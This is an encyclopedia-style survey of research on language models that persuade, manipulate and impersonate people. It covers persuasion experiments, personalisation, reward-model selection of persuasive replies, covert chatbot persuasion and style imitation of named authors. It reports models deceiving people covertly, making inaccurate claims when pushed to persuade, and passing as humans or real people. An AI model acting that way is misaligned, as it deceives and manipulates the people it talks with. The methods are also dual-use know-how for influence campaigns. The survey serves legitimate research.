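# Language models used for opinion manipulation and impersonation in social research and online text

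## Language models in social research, and what counts as misuse

A large language model (or model) is a program trained on very large amounts of text that continues or replies to whatever text a user supplies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Social scientists use models to label documents, interview people and test survey questions before giving them to people. People can also use the same models to argue with thousands of strangers under invented names, imitate a particular person's writing, or fill in surveys meant for humans. These possibilities matter most to computational social science, the study of social behaviour with large digital data sets and computer methods, because the field relies on text and answers collected online from people whom researchers never meet.

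### How a model writes, and what steers it

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, define a language model as an algorithm that predicts a probable next token from the tokens before it, a token being a word or some other short piece of text. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, write the same idea as a conditional probability:

p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

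This is the probability that the next token is xₙ, given all the tokens so far. A model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". The program randomly picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and computes the probabilities again for the longer text, until the reply is complete. Because each pick is random, the same input can produce different replies, which makes studies harder to repeat.

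The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that developers set by training. Developers first train the model on a huge general collection of text, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples so that its output more closely resembles those examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions, but it can also serve narrower purposes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations so that the models would copy what had worked.

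A prompt is the instructions and information that a model receives before it writes. It shifts the probabilities of what comes next, just as "eat" did, without changing the model's weights. A persona is a set of traits, such as age, party and education, that the prompt tells the model to write from. Personalisation instead supplies information about the reader. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added each participant's opinion on the issue and their stated reasons for it to the prompt, so that the model could fit its argument to that person.

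### What researchers use models for

The most routine use is annotation, which means labelling texts so that researchers can count and analyse them. Suppose a political scientist has 50,000 posts about a carbon tax and wants to know how many oppose it. The researcher gives the model definitions of "opposes", "supports" and "neither", followed by one post, and the model returns a label. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025), a review of language models in communication research, contrasts this with the older methods of having trained people read every text, using word lists, or training classifiers on many hand-labelled examples. A language model can often start from written instructions alone.

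Researchers can also knowingly use a model in place of a human subject, and a model used this way is a simulated respondent. The practice goes back to Argyle and colleagues, who called the result a "silicon sample". They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. For each real participant in several large American surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory from that person's recorded traits, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." In one task, the backstory ended by introducing a list of four words that describe supporters of the Democratic Party, and the model supplied the words.

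The reasoning behind the method is statistical. Let V be a vote and B a backstory. The share of votes in a population is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories B.

GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose writers are not a representative sample of voters, so the model's own mix of backstories, P(B), is wrong for most purposes. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the backstories from a nationally representative survey and used the model only to estimate P(V | B), how a person with a given backstory would vote. This correction does not help if the model's P(V | B) is wrong. They called the required match between model and population "algorithmic fidelity" and set four minimum criteria for it: the answers should be indistinguishable from human ones; a reader should be able to infer the backstory from them; they should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content;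 and the relationships among ideas, traits and behaviour should match those found in human data. Meeting these criteria does not guarantee a correct answer for any single individual, and Argyle and colleagues did not look for one.

Language models appeal to social researchers partly because they are cheap. The four-word task cost $29 on GPT-3, and researchers can pilot question wordings on a model before paying human participants. Researchers disagree on how far to trust model-generated samples; *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes their fidelity as uneven across questions and settings. Argyle and colleagues warned that a model able to reproduce a group's views could help someone target that group with misinformation, manipulation or fraud.

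In other studies the model talks with participants. In *Can AI interview?* by Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), either a person or a model interviewed university students by text chat about times they had needed help with their studies. The researchers set the main questions in advance, and the model wrote follow-up questions to suit each answer. They told every student on arrival whether the interviewer was a human or a machine. Persuasion experiments use much the same set-up, except that the model argues for a position.

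Researchers also analyse posts that people wrote for other reasons. A public health team might collect six months of posts about a new vaccine and chart the weekly share that express worry. Peng and Yang note that such data offer scale and immediacy but lack the control over respondents that a survey gives. The analysis also assumes that a person wrote each post and meant it, which researchers did not previously have to defend.

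Online surveys and paid crowd work both assume that a human writes the answers. On platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, researchers pay many people small sums to answer questions, label texts or take part in experiments. A worker can now paste the question into a chatbot and send back its reply. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that this does serious damage when researchers want human judgement or behaviour, and less when they want facts looked up. Guven and colleagues avoided the problem by seating their students on site, in rooms next to the interviewers, but this gives up most of the speed and reach of online research. The most extreme case is the machine respondent, a model that answers a survey while researchers believe the answers come from a human. It may use the same software, and even the same persona,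 as a simulated respondent.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" broadly to mean any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. It then distinguishes types of influence by how they treat the person's reasoning. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons without hiding its aim, and it succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a special case of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is a separate category in which a person's choices are forcibly restricted.

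Philosophers have found the boundary of manipulation hard to draw. One influential account defines it as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes this account to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. It covers false identities and secret aims, but not nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which the victim can hardly fail to notice. It may also be too broad. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that the account's scope depends on what has to stay hidden. If hiding a model's involvement is enough, then any influence from a model counts as manipulative unless someone discloses the model's role, even when the text is an accurate and helpful leaflet.

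Manipulation can be defined as changing someone's opinion by means they are not aware of or would object to, such as a hidden aim or a false identity. The definition has to include objection to answer the complaint about nagging. The leaflet is still a borderline case, because reasonable people will disagree about how much readers care who drafted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise calls the line between manipulation and legitimate influence contentious.

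Researchers and lawmakers also differ on whether manipulation has to succeed to count as harmful, which has legal consequences. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, a resulting change of belief or behaviour that is against the person's interest. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is narrower, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A covert campaign that changed nobody's mind would be harmful on the first view but could well fall outside the Act's prohibition.

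Misuse also requires a person who commits it. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) limit the term to deliberate use that may cause harm and to attacks on the systems themselves. They exclude accidents and malfunctions, so an annotation model that mislabels sarcastic posts can ruin a study without anyone having misused it.

### Three kinds of impersonation

Impersonation means presenting text written by a model as the work of a particular person, a member of a group, or simply a human. This three-way division follows *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), which classifies systems that imitate humans partly by their target, meaning whoever the system simulates.

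Imitating a named person requires material about that person, such as old emails. The purpose is not always hostile. Olteanu and colleagues mention a product that drafts a user's emails in the voice and tone of those already sent. Marchal and colleagues give a hostile case, in which AI-generated phone calls imitated President Biden in an apparent attempt to suppress votes in New Hampshire. The calls wronged Biden as well as their audience, because people may hold him to words he never spoke.

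Imitating a member of a group requires only a plausible set of traits. Meta ran an AI account called "Grandpa Brian" that posed as a retired African-American entrepreneur and had an entirely fictional biography. Such an account doesn't impersonate a real individual, but it speaks for a group that did not choose it. Olteanu and colleagues report the concern that models portray a group as outsiders see it, and as more uniform than it is.

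A language model can pass as human without an invented biography, as long as the other party assumes a person is typing. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" for systems that can do this reliably, and suggests that some of the worst harms may occur where people do not know they are talking to a machine.

The kinds of impersonation overlap, since a model posing as a nurse on a forum is also posing as a human. Terminology also varies. Marchal and colleagues use "impersonation" only for posing as real individuals and call the use of invented personas "sockpuppeting".

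### Who knows about it

Whether a system is a research tool or a means of deception often depends on who knows what it is doing. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a model made to imitate a particular author in a text-based guessing game. In one round the model took the author's place, one participant tried to impersonate the author, and another acted as interrogator. The participants did not know that one player was a machine, but the author did, and an ethics board had approved the concealment in advance. A facilitator watched each session live and could stop it if, for instance, the model named one of the author's friends. Afterwards the researchers told the participants that an AI had taken part.

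The same model, with the same weights and prompt, could write to the author's colleagues without his knowledge. The text might be word for word what it was in the laboratory, but the author would not have agreed to its use, there would be no outside check, and the readers would not be told the truth afterwards.

Concealment alone therefore does not determine whether a study counts as misuse, and persuasion experiments often need some. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the prompt instructed the model to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Akbulut and colleagues also gave their model a covert goal, then explained the study to participants in a video and a written text and required them to pass a quiz on it. These participants had at least signed up for a study. A covert experiment on the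 discussion site Reddit, in which nobody told users that they were arguing with a model, was far more contentious.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "The government should build more public housing" on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. The treatment group talks with a model that argues for the statement, and the control group does not. Everyone rates the statement again. If both groups began at an average of 50, and afterwards the treatment group stands at 58 and the control group at 51, the persuasive effect is

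58 − 51 = 7 percentage points.

The treatment group rose by 8 points, but the control group rose by 1 without any persuasion, perhaps because people reconsider when asked a question twice. Subtracting the control group's average rise removes that part. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the two groups are alike in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait, measured or not, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If people had chosen whether to talk to the model, the more persuadable might have volunteered.

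Hackenburg and colleagues followed this design with UK adults, who first read a consent form saying that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. They measured participants' starting opinions with three items and used them in the analysis to make the estimate more precise. Some participants dropped out after assignment, which can unbalance the groups if they lose different numbers or kinds of people. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers reran the analysis assuming that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

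The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the control group did. In the petition experiment, the control group also chatted with a model, but about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, so the comparison separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of using a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that leaned towards one side. Their figure measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and it would probably be larger if the control group had read nothing. Effects from the two designs are not directly comparable, even when both are reported in points on the same scale.

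An average also hides how the change is distributed. A seven-point average shift may mean that everyone moved by seven points, or that one person in ten moved by seventy and the rest didn't move, and these are very different outcomes for an election or a petition. A rating given minutes after a conversation also doesn't show whether the new opinion will last or whether the person will act on it. To find out, researchers have to contact participants again weeks later, or give them a real chance to act, such as signing the petition or donating money.

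## How models change opinions, and how much personalisation adds

People change their minds after arguing with a language model, sometimes considerably, but experiments so far suggest that personalising the arguments adds rather little. The amount of information the model supplies seems to matter far more than any facts it has about the reader. Political campaigns have long sent different leaflets to pensioners and students, but a model can write a separate argument for every reader at almost no extra cost, and much of the worry about persuasive AI concerns this ability.

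### From facts about a reader to an argument

Personalising a message requires information about the person receiving it, and the simplest way to get this is to ask. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had participants fill in a short form with their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They also cite earlier work in which programs estimated such traits from Facebook likes, Reddit posts and other online traces, so a persuader may not need to ask.

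The facts about the reader then go into the prompt. Suppose a model is asked to argue for a 20 mph speed limit in towns. A generic prompt states the position and tells the model to be persuasive. A personalised prompt adds that the reader rates her agreement at 30 out of 100, and that she drives a delivery van and can't let her rounds take longer. The reply is then more likely to discuss journey times than children walking to school.

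The same facts can help to choose among finished replies. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model, meaning a model that scores replies instead of writing to the user. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations so that, given a conversation so far, it predicted how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn the persuading model drafted k candidate replies, r₁ to rₖ, with k at least 12 in one study and 20 in the next. The system then sent

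r* = the rᵢ with the highest score R(h, rᵢ, z),

where h is the conversation so far and z is the personal information. Here z contained the person's starting opinion, their written reasons for it, and nine further items such as age, party and trust in AI. Leaving z out gives the same selection without personalisation, and the difference between the two versions shows what the personal information contributes.

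### What personalisation added in the largest experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. They tested personalisation by adding personal information to the prompt, the fine-tuning conversations or the reward model. Averaged over the three methods, personalisation raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any study.

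The wording of the instructions mattered more than personalisation. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. A basic prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.34 points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.60, a gain about five times as large as the one from personalisation. Two other ways of adapting to the listener, tying the case to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic prompt.

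Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies made two open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that is thought to be much larger. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Fine-tuning on conversations that had persuaded people made no clear difference.

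Participants who talked with the model were also persuaded more than those who read a 200-word message from it, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. In a conversation, the model can answer each person's own objections, which may partly explain why personal data supplied in advance adds so little.

### What the 81.2% figure compares

The published version of the debate study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), seems to point the other way, and several later papers cite it as evidence that personalisation works. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. A computer randomly assigned each participant a side. Each debate lasted ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the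 debate. In half of the conditions, one debater could see the form that the opponent had filled in.

The best-known result is a rise of 81.2% in the odds of greater agreement with one's opponent, with a 95% interval of 26.0% to 160.7%. It compares people who debated GPT-4 *with* their personal data against people who debated a human *without* it. Both the opponent and the data differ between these groups, so the figure cannot tell how much either contributed. GPT-4 without personal data had odds 21.9% above the same human baseline, a difference that chance could easily produce. Dividing one result by the other isolates personalisation:

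1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Personal data therefore raised GPT-4's own odds by about 49%. The article originally gave a P value of 0.04 for this comparison, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, and the interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. The 81.2% figure is unchanged, but the study no longer establishes that personalisation helped GPT-4.

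Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that, ties aside, GPT-4 with personal data would be the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812). Neither 64% nor 81% is the share of opponents the model persuaded.

Later accounts have misinterpreted these results in different ways. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) names the right comparison group, but infers that personalisation was crucial because GPT-4 without personal data did not significantly beat humans. That does not follow, because two results can fall on either side of a significance threshold and hardly differ. Only a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data can test whether personalisation mattered. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, treat the whole 81.2% as an increase in the *probability* of persuasion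 due to personalisation, and use it to plan the size of their own trial. In that trial, 835 people read texts on ten political questions, and the texts GPT-4 wrote from each reader's profile moved opinions no more than a neutral text did. The trial had no unpersonalised GPT-4 texts, so it cannot isolate the effect of the profile, but having the profile was clearly not enough to make GPT-4's texts persuasive.

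### Reconciling the two studies

Once the comparison is right, much of the conflict disappears. A standard formula turns an odds ratio (OR) into an effect in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread:

d = ln(OR) × √3/π

This gives a personalisation effect of about 0.22 standard deviations in the debates, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. If opinions in the 2025 UK experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, a figure assumed only for illustration, then 0.43 points would be about 0.02 standard deviations. That is about a tenth of the debate estimate but still inside its interval. The debate study, with about 150 debates in each condition, was too small to distinguish a negligible effect from a moderate one.

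The designs may also have produced different effects. Debaters argued a side that the computer had picked, so their arguments need not have reflected their beliefs, and the form could give GPT-4 information that the debate did not. The UK participants discussed their own opinions over an average of seven turns. Someone who objects to a speed limit because it slows deliveries will probably say so early on, and even an unpersonalised model can then use that fact. Neither study tested this explanation. The outcome measures also differ. One step on a 1–5 scale equals 25 points on a 0–100 scale, so the debate study could detect small shifts only when they moved someone into the next category.

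Other evidence on personalisation is just as mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports an experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored single messages to up to nine personal attributes. On average, these messages were no more persuasive than a well-written generic one. The survey suggests it is more useful to ask which kinds of personalisation work, and by how much, than whether personalisation works at all, since a persuader can always ignore information that doesn't help.

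Pooling the results of several studies in a meta-analysis doesn't help much here. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between models and human persuaders (standardised difference 0.02). But chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation among the estimates, so the average describes no particular setting well. Only one estimate involved personalisation, and it came from the same debate study. Five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025.

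### Donation appeals and hidden signals

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, to separate the effect of tailoring a text from the effect of tailoring it to the right reader. Each participant saw six short social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a bonus of ten cents among the charities or keep it. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone quite different, such as a young secular left-winger when the participant was an older religious conservative.

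Posts written by a model raised slightly more money than posts written by people. Personalisation helped only in the second experiment, and the first showed a penalty for false personalisation. A persuader who infers traits from online behaviour will get some of them wrong, so such a penalty would reduce any benefit. The sums were tiny, and participants saw all six posts together, which may have made differences in tone more noticeable than in an ordinary feed.

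Personalisation can also draw on signals that people don't realise they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot argued aloud against opinions they had chosen to defend. Each person had four conversations. In two of them, the model received changes in the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. Participants learned this only after the first two conversations, one with the signals and one without. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals, compared with 12 of 46 without them. The extra shift with the signals was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval equivalent to 1 to 18 points on a 0–100 scale.

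This is far more than the 0.43 points in the large UK experiments, but it comes from 24 people, and the signals were not the only difference between the conditions. The model without them also lacked the instructions to infer a state and choose a tone. When it had both, its replies contained questions less often, so a more assertive style could account for some of the effect. While the sensing was still secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 1.42 points higher on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Ratings fell after the disclosure, but the disclosure always came in the second half of the session, when people may also have been tired or used to the chatbot, so its effect cannot be isolated.

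### Information density, and the cost in accuracy

If personal data explains little of a model's persuasive effect, the number of factual claims it makes may explain more, since the prompt that asked for facts was successful. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation under the facts prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies had trained for release.

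A correlation of this kind doesn't establish whether the facts themselves change opinions. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this by removing one element at a time from conversations in which a model argued against a conspiracy theory. When the model could not use facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When it gave facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the full version. Telling the model to be brief halved its text and cut the number of claims from 26 to 18, again with no detectable loss of effect. Facts therefore seem necessary for a large effect, but beyond a certain number, more facts may add little.

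The facts that models cite are often wrong. In the UK experiments, a model with web search checked 466,769 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The share of accurate claims fell as persuasiveness rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% under the facts prompt and 78% under the other prompts. Reward-model selection also lowered accuracy, by about 2 points in the open-source models. In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

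The false claims don't appear to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to make many claims runs short of accurate ones. On an ordinary policy question, true facts can support either side, so requiring accuracy may not make a model much less persuasive.

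In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with language models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Instructing the models to provide only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

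### Models against expert persuaders

The volume of information also helps explain the most striking comparison between models and humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired 6,923 people with either a model or a human persuader for live text conversations, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

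| Human persuaders | Effect over control, in points | Models' lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They used a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but were not significantly more persuasive. The evidence that the models were more persuasive than the debaters comes only from that second study.

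The models' lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' message length and pace. Debaters had written about 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the models had written 294 words in under a second. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and model groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, with each doubling of claims associated with a similar gain. This fits the finding that a shorter conversation about a conspiracy theory can work as well as a long one. Because the restriction changed length, delay and content together, it doesn't prove that claims alone gave the models their advantage.

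The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour need not go together, and that conversations dense with information did less to produce political action. The 2026 team therefore told one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what a single donation achieves in a test with real money. The model competed with 18 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm that had spent seven years collecting for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the model raised giving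 by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers normally work face to face but had to type in this test.

### How long the effects last

One month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when people received a new bonus four and a half months later.

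The remaining 1.9 points are small, but they help answer the common doubt that participants in such experiments merely report the change they think the researchers want. People would have little reason to keep pretending months later. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, and not everyone returned, although the models' advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the missing participants.

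Whether a model argues for or against a person's existing view may also matter. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which a model tried either to reinforce or to undermine people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The model reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could increase their confidence. If this holds more widely, models would be better at raising doubts among an opponent's supporters than at strengthening the views of one's own.

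### Covert argument over eight weeks

In nearly all of these experiments, the sole purpose of the session was to discuss a political issue. An everyday chatbot secretly set up to persuade could do so only when a relevant topic came up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such a chatbot with 3,160 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a custom chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a model openly tried to persuade them.

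Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. One open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with only two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 points are a change in how many people choose an answer, so they are not comparable with effects on a 0–100 agreement scale.)

The covert figure depends on both how often the topic came up and how well the arguments worked when it did. If users rarely discussed economic policy, even good arguments would have had little effect on average. Concealment may not have weakened the arguments, since in the conspiracy experiments facts worked about as well without any attempt to persuade. Concealment might matter more for a chatbot that steered conversations towards its chosen topic, though users might then notice.

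Two other studies had different results on whether a model changes people's opinions when it discusses politics without being told to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), informational conversations had no detectable effect on people's positions, while models told to argue a side were clearly persuasive. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that opinions shifted relative to a control group even without persuasive instructions. The direction and size of the shift depended on the stance the model took. This suggests that a model can influence people just by taking a stance, but neither study shows how often this happens outside an experiment.

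### From paid participants to campaigns

An experiment with paid participants can show that a conversation caused a change of opinion, because people are assigned to conditions at random. Random assignment also makes it possible to compare methods fairly, which is how researchers know that telling a model to use facts persuades people more than telling it to make moral appeals. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven and Grok was the least.

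What these studies mostly leave out is whether anyone would have the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, draw on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In simple terms,

average shift = share of people who receive the message × average shift among those who do.

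If 2% of voters accept an invitation to chat with a campaign's model and their opinions move by 10 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.2 points. An advert that moves opinions by only 1 point would achieve the same average shift if it reached 20% of voters. Paying study participants almost entirely removes the need to persuade people to start the chat, and it gives every participant a reason to read what the model writes.

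Some evidence suggests that people stay in these conversations for more than the money. In the 2025 UK experiments, participants could leave with full pay after two turns, yet conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. But these people had already signed up for a study, and nothing else was competing for their attention. In 2026 the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. They add that their persuaders were all strangers to the participants, whereas much persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients. In an election, the voter would probably also hear from the other side.

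Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models can persuade people but doubts that this easily translates into real-world influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use software that out-argues champion debaters, its effects should be visible by now. He finds no evidence of them.

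The eight-week experiment supports this scepticism for everyday chatbots, but the lack of evidence about campaigns is harder to interpret. The 2026 paper cites reports that some campaigns already use models to hold text conversations with voters, but an election result cannot reveal a shift of a point or less among the voters they reached. To measure such a shift, a campaign would have to leave a random share of its voters uncontacted, survey both groups and publish the results.

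## Imitating how a particular person writes

A language model can imitate how a specific person writes, such as a colleague, an online reviewer or a politician, and readers may then trust the text as much as they trust that person. How well an imitation works depends largely on who or what judges it. Readers often believe the real person wrote the text, even when the model had little information to work from. Statistical tests of authorship have mostly distinguished the model's text from the person's own writing when the model had only a few writing samples.

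### Descriptions, samples and fine-tuning

The easiest way to make a model imitate a particular person is to describe them in the prompt. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) used the first paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article, which typically covers their origins, career and political party. The model can also draw on whatever it learned about a public figure in training. It usually has no such knowledge of a private person, so if the prompt describes only "a retired teacher with a dry sense of humour", the model has to guess details such as how that person punctuates a text message.

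A prompt can include samples of a person's past writing, which researchers call few-shot prompting. The samples show the person's habits directly. If someone's messages all begin with "right so" and never end in a full stop, the model becomes more likely to reproduce those patterns, even if nobody has noticed or described them.

Another option is to fine-tune the model on the person's own writing. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used the chat histories of consenting people to train models to produce the person's actual reply from the conversation before it. Fine-tuning teaches style more readily than the facts of someone's life, so the researchers added a memory. One model condensed up to 11 years of messages into separate experiences and grouped these into broader themes, and another looked up the relevant ones during a chat.

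Developers can also fine-tune a model on many other people's writing. The model then learns what a type of text, such as a social media reply, usually looks like, and the prompt provides information about the person to imitate. Any improvement from this training may have little to do with that person.

### Measuring the distance between two texts

Authorship verification is a statistical test of whether the same person wrote two texts. One common version uses an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. If a and b are the lists for two texts, the embedding distance is

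d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it can rise to 2 as they diverge. What a small distance means depends on how developers trained the embedding model. To compare authors, they train it to give similar numbers to texts by the same person, even on different subjects. Other embedding models compare meaning, so the distance between two strangers' complaints about the same late train would be small. Distances from different embedding models are therefore not comparable.

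Researchers also need a threshold to decide whether two texts have the same author. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set theirs using Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each. They formed 2,144 same-author pairs and 2,144 different-author pairs from the reviews of 2,144 people who had each written at least six. They found the distance that best separated the two sets, and repeated the procedure ten times. Same-author pairs were 0.1967 apart on average, and different-author pairs were 0.3713 apart. The threshold was 0.2648, and any pair closer than that counted as the work of one author.

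The test makes some mistakes even with human writing. Given a random pair of reviews by the same person and a random pair by different people, it correctly places the different-author pair further apart about 96% of the time.

### Six models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then had six models imitate 100 of these reviewers. Each model received three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one about a kind of product the samples did not cover. In a simple prompt, the researchers told the model to learn the person's style. In a more detailed one, they mentioned features such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. With two sets of samples per person and two prompts, each model wrote 400 reviews.

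| Model | Average distance, simple prompt | Average distance, detailed prompt | Counted as same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3052 | 0.2955 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3845 | 0.3695 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.4470 | 0.5323 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.4484 | 0.4495 | 0% |
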